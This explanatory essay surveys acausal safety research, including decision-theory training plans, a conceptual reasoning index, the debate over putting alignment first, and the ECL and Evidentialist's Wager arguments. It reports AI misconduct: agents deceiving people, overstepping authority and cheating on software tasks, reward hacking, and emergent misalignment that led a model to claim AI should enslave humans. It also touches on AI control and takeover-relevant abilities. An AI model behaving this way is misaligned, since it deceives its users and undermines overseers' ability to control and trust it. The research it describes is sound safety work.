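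The distinction between knowledge and preferences matters because a model could know exactly what EDT recommends and still prefer CDT. The team wanted to learn how training affects both. In one proposed experiment, researchers would change a model's stated opinions about decision theory and see whether its choices in particular problems also changed.

Another experiment would go in the opposite direction. Researchers would train models to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma against themselves, rewarding each player for its own winnings. The team expects this to teach CDT-like play. The researchers would then ask the models about decision theory in general. If the models' opinions had moved towards CDT, that would suggest a company could accidentally give an AI a general decision theory while training it for something else.

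The results would guide attempts to change models. The team proposed writing system prompts (standing instructions to a model), datasets, and guidance for the contractors whose ratings companies use in training. It also wanted to write good examples of decision-theoretic reasoning and add them to the text that models learn from. Some of this would need AI companies' cooperation, so the team hoped to become the people companies consult on acausal questions. It admitted having little experience with this kind of persuasion.

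Companies might have reason to resist, because an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has less incentive to coordinate with its copies without communicating, and so may be easier to control. The team thinks companies could train particular systems towards CDT for this purpose without undermining the team's plans, but doubts they would take enough care by default.

The team did not intend to publicise much of the work because it is so esoteric, but the team might openly promote some related habits. A model that advises millions of people could check whether a recommendation would do harm if every instance of the model made it. A restaurant recommendation that is good for one person may be bad if everyone in the city receives it. This applies the reasoning of the two copies to an everyday problem, and an AI company could value this habit without accepting anything about distant civilisations.

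Nguyen's Manifund account lists five donations totalling $80,050, and Nguyen withdrew the money around May 2026. The team planned to use it mainly for Cooper's salary. Thomas Larsen contributed even though he thought the team might well make no progress and was unsure that progress would help.

### CLR's manual for overseers

The "overseer's manual" that CLR has summarised for its collaborators addresses much the same danger as the first half of the team's argument. As its name suggests, it is intended for people who supervise AI systems.

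CLR thinks AI systems may need wisdom before they trade acausally, and this wisdom involves more than skill at tasks. Suppose an AI must estimate how likely a distant civilisation is to make decisions the way the AI does. Even if the AI has an excellent record of forecasting events on Earth, nobody can check its forecasts about a place that no signal will ever come from. Experiments also can't establish which decision theory it ought to use. Its overseers might therefore be unable to recognise a mistake even after the AI had made it.

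Overseers can follow the manual's advice only while they are in charge and have time to intervene, so it would be of little use once an unaligned AI had taken control. The Manifund team hopes to give models better reasoning in advance, which might matter whether or not overseers keep control. But that means deciding now what counts as better reasoning, and changing models while people still disagree about the answer, which leaves less room to change course than advising overseers does.

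The two groups have not treated these as rival plans. The team's list of further projects includes designing a policy for how AI systems should handle requests that might lead them to learn or reveal harmful acausal information, which would require overseers to take an interest. For 2026, CLR planned to ask people in acausal safety for comments on its SPI proposals. It also considered combining those proposals with efforts to get AI systems to think about open-minded decision theory, which concerns how an agent can revise its plans when it discovers considerations it had missed.

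### The turn to conceptual reasoning

Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen were already trying to improve language models' conceptual reasoning when they wrote their proposal, while also studying theoretically how agents might learn to cooperate with others like themselves. By the end of 2025, this work on conceptual reasoning had become their main project. Nguyen explains in a progress update that many of the team's most promising plans involve doing acausal research with AI assistants, and much of this research is conceptual. The team wanted assistants that could help with it as early as possible.

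Conceptual questions are ones people must settle largely by argument because they have no practical way to check the answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025) gives ethics and the nature of consciousness as examples. Companies train their models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. The team fears that this will leave models comparatively weak at philosophy and at planning for advanced AI.

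*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* (Nguyen, Oesterheld and Cooper, November 2025) describes a collection of positions and critiques of them. Human experts judged arguments instead of conclusions, rating each critique on seven criteria, including its strength, its clarity and how central its target was to the position. One rating could take more than half an hour. To check that the ratings reflected more than one person's taste, several researchers rated the same 50 critiques and then spent about eight hours discussing their disagreements.

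By August 2026 Oesterheld and Cooper had moved from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Nguyen from the Polaris Research Institute in Berkeley, to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and all three were collaborating with Anthropic. That month, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combined three benchmarks into a single score. The rated arguments, by then 1,461 of them, count for 60 per cent of it. A test of whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent counts for 20 per cent. For example, it might check that the model never rates two claims as more likely to be true together than either is alone.

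DTBench's knowledge questions make up the remaining 20 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of them correctly. The index leaves out the questions about attitudes, so it measures whether models can reason well. The original proposal also covered which decision theory they would choose to follow.

Some people in AI safety object to the new project. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that many weaknesses in current models hold back both safety research and general AI research, so correcting them could speed up AI as a whole. One of the people behind the decision theory dataset replied that AI companies already work so hard on general abilities that a small team can add little, but that it can make a real difference to neglected skills such as philosophy. The same person conceded that there is more reason to worry about abilities that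 companies are not trying to develop but that could help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in the schemes people use to control it.

The team's turn to conceptual reasoning has made its work relevant to many more people, since better conceptual reasoning could help with alignment and AI policy as well as acausal trade. It has also made acausal safety a smaller part of that work. MATS's page *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, written for applicants to a research mentoring programme, lists acausal trade as one of several subjects that AI will soon be advising people on. Oesterheld tells applicants that the team still takes "a keen interest" in projects aimed directly at acausal interactions, but he expects only a small minority of applicants to be suited to such work. By the end of 2025 the team had drafted 10 to 15 posts introducing the field, but Nguyen's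 list of published posts up to September 2026 includes none of them.

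## The case for putting alignment first

A person can believe that failed bargains between AI systems might be catastrophic and still think alignment should come first. An AI that pursues goals nobody intended is a nearer and probably more likely danger than a war with aliens or a threat from an unreachable civilisation. Solving alignment would also give people the help of an AI that understands exotic bargaining far better than they do. Until then, any capable researcher who studies distant agents is not working on alignment, which may decide whether humans have a future.

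### Indifference as the likelier failure

Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter review of CLR's 2020 agenda favored other safety research, partly because an indifferent AI seemed more likely than a threat that ends in vast suffering. An AI that doesn't care about people could destroy them while pursuing something else. A threat ends in vast suffering only if someone is able and willing to create the suffering, a rival cares about preventing it, and the bargaining between them fails, and each extra condition makes that outcome less likely.

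The contributor who summarised the agenda for the newsletter was more sympathetic and thought extortion could play an important part in the worst outcomes, but worried more about AI systems that behave differently in unfamiliar situations and resist correction.

Another commenter asked whether a focus on s-risks changed the technical work. The commenter suggested that being open about one's moral goals might simplify or direct that work, compared with first learning how to give an AI any goals and letting "future-us figure out what the moral goals are". Clifton answered that the focus affects which problems a researcher takes up first.

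By 2026 there was much more evidence about how AI systems misbehave. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* adds that, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *AISN #76* reports that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

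There may not be much time left to solve alignment. According to 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as it automates AI research. The leading companies plan to control superintelligence in broadly similar ways. A researcher at Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that these plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

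Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and said he knew of no particularly compelling argument that it happens by default. So a person can prioritize alignment over conflict research without expecting alignment to fail.

The cheating that METR found shows that companies cannot yet reliably get the behaviour they want from their AI systems, though it is weaker evidence that an AI will try to take over. Researchers can at least observe the problem in current systems and test remedies, which they cannot do for a threat from a civilisation that no signal will ever reach.

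### Leaving exotic bargains to an aligned AI

People who would defer this research first question who would do the bargaining. In an online debate about whether distant civilisations might offer a misaligned AI something in exchange for sparing humanity, one participant pointed out that humans can't currently make their decisions depend on those of aliens, and can't rescue any aliens in return. Humanity's successor would have to make such deals on its behalf, and that successor would probably be a friendly AI in a world where people had solved alignment.

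If alignment succeeds, the aligned AI can study decision theory for as long as it needs before it deals with anyone. It could also learn much more than people know about which civilisations are likely to exist and what they want. If alignment fails, an AI with other goals will control the resources, and it will bargain for those goals regardless of what humans have written about bargaining. In either case, a year of alignment research seems more useful than a year spent guessing at what a superintelligence would work out for itself.

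This is a strong argument against trying to settle the theory of acausal trade now. It is a weaker argument against work on how the first powerful systems behave, because they might make lasting mistakes before anyone can consult a wiser system.

One advocate of s-risk research argues that it is more tractable than alignment because nobody would have to force a solution on AI developers. If someone found a way for AI systems to avoid destructive conflict, every AI, aligned or not, would have a selfish reason to adopt it. But AIs would also have a selfish reason to look for a solution themselves, so the same incentive that makes the research look tractable also seems to make it less important that humans do it.

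### Critch's acausal normalcy

The mathematician Andrew Critch thinks two civilisations would do better to write arguments or formal proofs about each other than to simulate each other. Arguments and proofs take much less computation and can finish, whereas each simulation would have to include the other civilisation's simulations, and so on without end. Critch uses his example of trading paperclips for animal welfare to introduce the simulation story, which he rejects.

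He illustrates this with a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that two civilisations both keep a certain norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose each civilisation will keep the norm if it can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true. Together their policies give □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, and *x* follows in six lines:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
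2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). By line 1, a proof of *x* would also yield a proof of the statement in brackets.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the civilisations' combined policy.
4. □*x* → *x*. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of the statement in brackets.
6. *x*. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Neither civilisation has had to simulate the other. But the lemma applies only to agents that have adopted this kind of policy and can reason about each other's policies. It also holds for any *x*, so it cannot show which norms distant civilisations would choose.

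Critch's answer to that question is more speculative. He expects civilisations to look for norms that a great many others would also endorse, and he thinks respect for boundaries is a good candidate. On Earth, this means asking before entering someone's home. Aliens would likewise need some form of consent before visiting Earth, and an acausally separate civilisation would need it before filling our region with copies of itself. He thinks moral philosophers have long reasoned in a similar way.

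If Critch is right, acausal considerations mostly give people a little more reason to be honest, peaceful and merciful. He says they are not especially dominant on most views of AI safety. He also doesn't think they solve the problem of making AI safe, because he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms, which humans already often break. He doesn't think the norms could require a species to accept its own extinction, because most existing species want to survive and would not have agreed to such a rule.

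Wei Dai asked why distant civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge their values into a single utility function. Critch replied that merging also requires norms, for example to deal with an agent that has exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. Dai's other objection is harder to answer. He thinks a civilisation like ours runs a very high risk of losing control of its AI, so unaligned AIs might make up most of the acausal economy, and it is difficult to say what they would agree on.

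Another commenter accepted that stable norms might exist among mature civilisations but doubted that they would protect one as unprepared as ours. Critch agreed that humans seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon. That risk would be a reason to work on alignment even if he is wrong about how benign the norms are. But if the norms are harsh, the acausal safety team has more reason to worry about what an aligned AI might agree to. The case against their research therefore depends more on Critch's optimism than the case for alignment does.

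### What a year of research is worth

Someone who could work on either subject gives up a year of alignment research for each year spent on acausal and extraterrestrial conflict. That loss could be considerable, because AI reliability and security are short of researchers with the necessary technical skills, according to *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025).

A researcher's year of work on a problem is worth *p* × *L* × *d*, where *p* is the chance of the bad outcome, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *d* is the share of the risk that the work removes. The year is better spent on conflict than on alignment if this product is larger for conflict.

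Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of catastrophic misalignment is 10 per cent, that of catastrophic conflict is 0.1 per cent, and both would cause equal losses. A thousand people work on alignment and ten on conflict, and each group removes one per cent of its risk in a year. Each alignment researcher then removes one part in 100,000 of the misalignment risk, and each conflict researcher removes one part in 1,000 of the conflict risk.

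The year of alignment work is worth 0.1 × *L* × 0.00001, or one millionth of *L*. The year of conflict work is worth 0.001 × *L* × 0.001, which is the same amount. The two are equal because conflict is a hundred times less likely but its field is a hundred times less crowded.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Its values are in millionths of the loss from misalignment.

| Change | Alignment year | Conflict year |
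|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict would be ten times as great a loss | 1 | 10 |
| Conflict has a probability of 0.01 per cent | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fifty people work on conflict | 1 | 0.2 |
| Later AI systems would do nine tenths of the conflict work anyway | 1 | 0.1 |
| *d* falls with the square root of staff | 1 | 0.1 |

The last row needs some explanation. In the first calculation, *d* is inversely proportional to the number of staff, so a researcher in the smaller field achieves a hundred times as much. If *d* is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, the advantage is only tenfold, which isn't enough to make up for the lower probability.

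There is no good evidence for either rule. Researchers in a new field can sometimes pick the easiest problems, which would give each of them a large effect. But ten people without good methods or feedback may all achieve very little, and then their small number is no advantage.

The probability of conflict is at least as uncertain. Shah has estimated a 10 per cent chance of an existentially bad alignment failure under particular assumptions, but CLR has not published a comparable figure for conflict. Raising or lowering the guess for conflict tenfold is enough to decide the result of the calculation. The calculation therefore can't show that alignment should come first, but it does show how much the case for conflict research depends on that research being neglected.

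The choice also depends on a researcher's skills. CLR said that game theory, economics, formal philosophy and theoretical physics would be useful backgrounds for its August 2026 course on SPIs. An experienced machine-learning engineer who moved to conflict research would give up a lot of alignment work. A philosopher who would be only a third as productive in alignment would give up much less and, with the starting numbers, should choose conflict research.

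### What alignment is worth on a suffering-focused view

Equal losses are a poor assumption for someone whose main concern is suffering. Such a person may regard human extinction as a much smaller loss than an s-risk. They may also doubt that preventing extinction is good at all, because survivors could settle space and spread suffering there.

Lukas Gloor, who helped define s-risks, once argued that alignment should be an exception to this doubt. A nuclear war might end or delay space settlement, but a misaligned superintelligence would probably settle space itself to gain resources. If it did not care about suffering, it might create suffering minds whenever they were slightly useful, for example as worker programs or in simulations of evolution. A compassionate AI would use less efficient methods to avoid creating such minds.

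Gloor also saw that partial success could be worse than failure. An AI meant to create as many happy minds as possible might create vast numbers of minds in conditions that make some of them miserable. Its designers might lock in a definition of suffering too early and leave out simple digital minds they would later have come to care about. An AI with human values would also be a target for the threats to cause suffering that CLR fears most.

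He judged that alignment work would be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers gave these dangers little attention, and strongly positive if they took great care to avoid them. He favoured AI systems that let people correct them, and limited systems that could give people more time without acting on a complete account of human values.

Gloor was less sure about the benefits in a later post, *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks*. AI companies would try to align their systems even if altruistic researchers stopped helping, so it is hard to tell whether more alignment work raises or lowers s-risks. Either way, he expected the effect to be smaller than that of work aimed directly at s-risks. The question-and-answer thread *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* raises a similar doubt. An AI with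 no interest in consciousness might kill everyone without causing astronomical suffering, so preventing its takeover could make some s-risks more likely.

This weakens the claim that alignment should come first on every ethical view. But Gloor's later post gives alignment researchers an important role in reducing s-risks, because they are most likely to understand how powerful AI systems work inside. Among other projects, he suggests that they try to prevent spiteful or sadistic traits and stop early systems from modelling distant superintelligences. The second project could protect those early systems against acausal threats before anyone has settled the underlying theory.

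Some of these projects would be useful even if alignment failed, since people might still influence what kind of misaligned AI they ended up with. This is a gap in the deferral argument, which assumes that everything after a failure is beyond human control. Gloor accepts that it may be too early to design the safeguards, and asks alignment researchers to watch for when they become practical.

### How experts rank multi-agent research

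Research on how AI systems deal with each other has support well beyond CLR. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance, defined as how much solving its main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and on tractability, defined as how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would bring. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two average scores to measure each area's promise.

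| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.88 |

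Evaluations of multi-agent systems came seventh and the security of those systems eighth, and every multi-agent area was in the top 30. They scored well above two long-standing alignment projects at the bottom of the table. One tries to get a model to reveal what it knows, and the other tries to train increasingly capable systems while keeping them tied to human judgement. These scores give little support to the view that alignment in general should come before all multi-agent work.

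The survey provides much less support for research on acausal or alien conflict. It defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic losses, a tiny fraction of the harm in an s-risk. None of the research areas in the table concerns distant agents, and respondents generally preferred practical evaluation to theory. But the theory that scored worst was about how machine learning works, so this doesn't show what they think of bargaining theory.

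Only six or seven people rated each of the multi-agent areas in the table. Respondents chose subjects they knew well, and O'Brien and colleagues could not rule out that people favoured their own fields. The survey's discussion of multi-agent risk cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include Caspar Oesterheld and CLR's former director Jesse Clifton. So some of the people concerned about exotic conflict have also helped to make the case for studying ordinary conflict.

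### Personas and the overlap with alignment

Much of CLR's recent work doesn't require a choice between conflict and alignment. When Taylor and Cook set out CLR's plans for 2025, they were considering three subjects for experiments: the personas that language models develop, how models behave in long interactions with each other, and AI assistance with strategy research. CLR chose personas, although studying interactions between models was closer to its traditional interest in bargaining.

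A persona, in this sense, is a set of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Training a model to show one of the traits can bring out the others. CLR researchers helped discover an example called emergent misalignment. They and their collaborators trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. CLR's summary of the later *Nature* paper gives rates of misaligned answers as high as 50 per cent in some cases.

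The apparent intention behind the training examples mattered. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the data so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In a different experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 only to express a liking for unpopular music, architecture and similar things, and it still gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

CLR then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove it before anyone uses the model. In a simple test, they trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model wrote in English but still used capitals. The instruction had made the Spanish unsurprising, so training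 did less to change the model's general habits.

CLR reports that Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, and against the wider misalignment that can result. But later experiments in 2026 showed that prompts similar to the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted trait, and researchers have been testing ways to prevent this.

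All of this is alignment research, but CLR has a further reason for doing it. *A Case for Model Persona Research* explains that if AI systems end up misaligned, it would be much better for them to be indifferent to people than malicious. CLR thus accepts Shah's distinction between the two kinds of failure, but wants to prevent the less likely and worse one.

The overlap affects the opportunity cost. Suppose a year of work on personas does 80 per cent as much for alignment as a year of ordinary alignment work, and half as much against catastrophic conflict as a year of work directly on conflict. With the starting numbers above, it is worth 1.3, more than a year of either alternative. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also followed up the work on emergent misalignment, so some of the benefit might have come without CLR. If so, the 80 per cent could be far too high.

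Personas might also matter less as AI improves. CLR acknowledges that a perfectly rational AI's behaviour would follow from its goals, beliefs and decision theory, which would leave little for a persona to explain. The work is a bet that the first very powerful systems will resemble today's. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* defends the bet by arguing that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely, so it makes sense to study something that could be useful in many scenarios.

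Under the same agenda, CLR's work moves further from bargaining. Its earlier experiments focused on traits that could lead to suffering through conflict, while the new ones also cover AI systems that aim to cause suffering for other reasons, such as sadism. In the first half of 2026, CLR decided to narrow the programme to malevolent personas.

Someone deciding whether to work on SPIs or acausal safety still faces a real choice. Even if sadism is prevented, two well-meaning AI systems could make incompatible demands, and a kind AI could misjudge what a distant civilisation will do. An alignment researcher who took up either problem would have to set aside other work, and would need some confidence that the problem was real.

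## Whether the acausal premises are strong enough to act on

Research on acausal conflict can deserve priority only if four claims are all true. The world has to extend far beyond anything we could reach. It has to contain many agents who make decisions as we do, or as our AI systems will. That similarity has to count as a reason for action under the right decision theory. And somebody has to be able to work out, at least roughly, what the distant agents want. If each claim were 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability that all four are true would be about 24 per cent.

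*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives the most detailed argument that needs all four premises. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and it later became known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

### The donation game

Oesterheld starts from a simplified version of a game that the writer Douglas Hofstadter ran with twenty friends and colleagues. Each player decides alone. Cooperating adds $2 to every other player's winnings, and defecting adds $5 to one's own. Each player gets $5 if everyone defects and 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone cooperates. Under causal decision theory (CDT), a player defects because that brings an extra $5 whatever the others do.

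Under evidential decision theory (EDT), whether to cooperate depends on how similar the players are. If one player's cooperating raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by *r*, cooperating is worth an extra 38*r* dollars to that player, which exceeds $5 once *r* is above about 13 per cent. With 2,000 players instead of 20, an *r* of about one in 800 would be enough. ECL needs a large world because agents can be less alike when there are more of them.

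Oesterheld applies the game to distant civilisations by imagining someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any is left. That person can remove a little more suffering, for a gain of 1 unit, or create a happy and inventive society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with wider interests. Far away, an agent who cares about art lives among interesting things and a great deal of misery, which it could relieve with little effort. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

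An agent can benefit from helping another even if the help it receives comes from someone else. A may be able to benefit only B, B only C, and C only A, but all three still gain if they make the same decision to help, and none of them has to check what the others did.

### How large the world is

Physics supports the claim about size fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues list three ways the world could contain a vast number of agents, any one of which would be enough. Space may be infinite. Our universe may be one bubble among many, as eternal inflation implies. Or quantum events may constantly split the world into branches, as the many-worlds interpretation holds.

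None of the acausal premises is certain. A footnote to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* cites an analysis that puts the probability that space is exactly flat, and therefore infinite, at 98.6 or 46.2 per cent, depending on the starting assumptions. In the comments, a reader objected that no measurement could distinguish an infinite universe from a very large finite one.

ECL needs only a great many agents, though, not infinitely many. Its defenders also argue that our choices matter more if the world is large, so we should act mainly with that possibility in mind. But someone who cares about average rather than total welfare would have more influence in a small world, and might conclude that they should act mainly with a small world in mind.

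The three possibilities also differ in how useful they are for trade. Many-worlds would include the agents most like us, in branches that recently split from ours, but most of them would want what we want and so have little to offer.

### Whether correlation is a reason to act

Most philosophers who specialise in decision theory reject the reasoning that ECL depends on. One of their oldest objections to EDT is that it appears to recommend acting on correlations that nobody should act on. In an example Oesterheld takes from Yudkowsky, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses. The gum itself is protective. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers, and among people without it the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. But chewers as a group die far more often, because most of them have the gene. Chewing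 therefore seems to be evidence of having the gene, so EDT appears to recommend not chewing, even though the gum lowers the risk of death.

Oesterheld replies that the gene influences the decision from outside, whereas similar agents reach the same decision because they go through the same reasoning, so a decision theory can give weight to the connection between similar agents but not to the one between gene and choice. Under several such theories, one would chew the gum and still cooperate with a copy. He also argues that EDT may not give the bad advice, because a person who has read the study and thought about it decides for reasons that the people in the study did not have, so the choice reveals little about the gene.

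An agent that follows causal decision theory would accept part of the conclusion. If it knew that someone would copy it tonight and make it play against the copies tomorrow, it would commit today to cooperating, because that would cause the copies to cooperate too. But it would have no reason to make this commitment for the sake of agents that already exist far away, which are the agents that evidential cooperation in large worlds is about.

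No experiment can settle the dispute, so anyone deciding whether to act on ECL has to do so while unsure which theory is right.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends even if CDT is much more likely to be correct.

In an adapted version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds a dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second box holds ten doses if a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking only the second box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by exactly one life.

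On these figures, a player who gives EDT a probability of only 1 per cent should take both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is much less than 0.99 × 1. But suppose that other altruists face the same choice elsewhere, and that taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by 1 per cent. Each altruist then raises only the stakes under EDT. With 1,025 of them, the two products are equal, and with more than that, the player should take one box.

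A simpler version shows what the argument depends on. Let *p* be the probability one gives to EDT, *N* the number of other agents, *r* the amount by which one's cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates, *b* the benefit from each who does, and *c* the cost of cooperating. If CDT is right, cooperating loses *c*. If EDT is right, it gains *N* × *r* × *b* and loses *c*. Weighting the two by their probabilities, cooperation pays when

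*p* × *N* × *r* × *b* > *c*.

With *p* = 0.05, *N* = 10,000 and *b* = *c* = 1, cooperation is worthwhile only if *r* is above 0.002. The left side is 5 when *r* is 0.01 but only 0.5 when *r* is 0.001, and nobody knows how to measure *r* for a distant civilisation to within a factor of ten. An advocate can answer by raising *N*, since a million agents would make the left side 50 even at the lower value of *r*, but the argument then depends on how large an *N* one is willing to assume.

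### Objections to the Wager

People who are unsure which moral theory is right often have no common unit for comparing what is at stake under each. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare, because supporters of EDT and CDT can value a saved life equally and disagree only about which probabilities to use. Comparing stakes does not always favour EDT. In their example, the boxes contain money for a good charity. An evil twin, who always chooses as you do, faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The stakes are then $10,000 under CDT and only $4,800 under EDT.

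It is less clear whether people should weigh the theories against each other at all. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. Paying $5 to read it before choosing seems sensible when lives depend on the choice, but following either theory gives no reason to buy it, since each already implies a choice. So it seems that people should, in some sense, allow for their uncertainty. But they may also be uncertain how to do that, then uncertain how to handle that second uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues have no solution to this regress and regard the question as open.

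An evil twin, who reasons as we do but wants the opposite, lowers the stakes of our decision under EDT, and a great many of them might cancel the stakes entirely. An AI can in principle combine any goal with any way of reasoning, so perhaps as many correlated agents oppose our values as share them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. But knowing that the balance probably tips one way gives no guidance to someone who has no idea which way.

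A better reply is that we know of at least one agent who reasons as we do and shares our values, but of none who reasons as we do and has opposite values. People who reason alike may also tend to want similar things. This reply supports the Wager but poses a problem for ECL, which needs agents who reason alike and want different things.

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over a wallet. ECL may seem open to the same objection, since it also multiplies small numbers by very large ones. Oesterheld responds by comparing it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue. Any one ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains hundreds that are. Likewise, a slight influence on each of a billion agents would almost certainly amount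 to a real influence on some of them.

This works for *r*, so long as the agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another. It does not work for *p*, because if CDT is right, cooperating achieves nothing however many agents there are. A *p* of 5 per cent is not tiny, but even if *p* were one in a billion, a large enough *N* would still make the left side of the inequality exceed *c*.

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose that one may discount a very small chance of a great reward when many other such chances are symmetrical to it. They model this on an old reply to Pascal's argument for believing in God, that many possible gods might reward different beliefs. The proposal has some force against acausal deals with particular agents, since for every distant being who would reward an act, one can imagine another who would punish it.

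ECL is less exposed to it. Someone who learned that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated would normally raise their estimate of how many others do. Agents also can't all do the opposite of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing. Oesterheld shows that in a large group the average correlation can be strongly positive but at most very slightly negative.

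If the universe is infinite, infinitely many agents receive ten doses when the player takes one box, and infinitely many receive one dose when the player takes both. The two totals are equal in ordinary arithmetic, so the choice would seem not to matter. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the options inside a region centred on the player and letting the region grow. An option is better overall if it is better in every such region beyond a certain size.

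Moving the same people around, without making any of them better or worse off, can reverse the verdict. Rules that avoid this problem leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that a person who wants to avoid leaving so many worlds incomparable will probably accept a view that supports the Wager.

### Agents who decide alike and want different things

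The inequality treats *N* and *b* as unrelated. That fits medicine better than trade, because an altruist values every life that another altruist saves. In trade, civilisations with different values have to divide their help among many recipients, so the more recipients there are, the less each can expect from any one civilisation. Oesterheld's own calculation shows this. If *n* agents each help *k* others chosen at random, the chance that a given agent helps you is *k*/*n*, so you can expect *k* helpers however large *n* is, and your gain doesn't grow with the population.

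The inequality also leaves out a disadvantage of cooperating. An agent that cooperates gets evidence that distant agents with the same values are cooperating too, and so are spending less on those values. Nguyen and colleagues include this in an example with a million agents. Each can either take $1 for its own values or distribute $3 evenly among the values of all million. Ten thousand of them, including the one deciding, share the same values. The deciding agent's choice raises by 0.002 the probability that each other agent in this group chooses the same way, and by 0.001 the probability for each of the 990,000 agents outside it. The table shows the expected amount of money for the deciding agent's values.

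| Where the money comes from | If it defects | If it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Its own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents with the same values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **$21.00** | **$30.33** |

Cooperating is worth more here because the agent has half as much influence on those with other values as on those who share its own. If it had only a third as much, the two options would be almost equal. With a tenth as much, cooperating would be worth about $7 and defecting would still be worth $21. Even then, cooperating would be worth slightly more than defecting if each cooperator could distribute $10 instead of $3.

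The answer therefore depends on this ratio and on the size of the gains from trade. Nguyen and colleagues call the ratio "highly contested", though Nguyen personally believes it is high enough.

*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Buhler, 2023) argues that the acausal premises are too weak to act on. Buhler accepts that people should, in theory, take part in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). But he thinks two agents' decisions are connected only if the agents accept compatible decision theories, process information in nearly the same way, and have come across compatible evidence. A person's beliefs can change with mood or with who happens to present an argument, so even the same person's decisions on different days might not be connected.

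Buhler argues that agents who decide as we do will mostly have histories like ours, and therefore values like ours. He compares them to animals that look and behave exactly alike, which could have evolved separately but usually share an ancestor. The few agents with different histories will have values we can't predict. DiGiovanni, in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also thinks it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values. He applies this view to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences as well.

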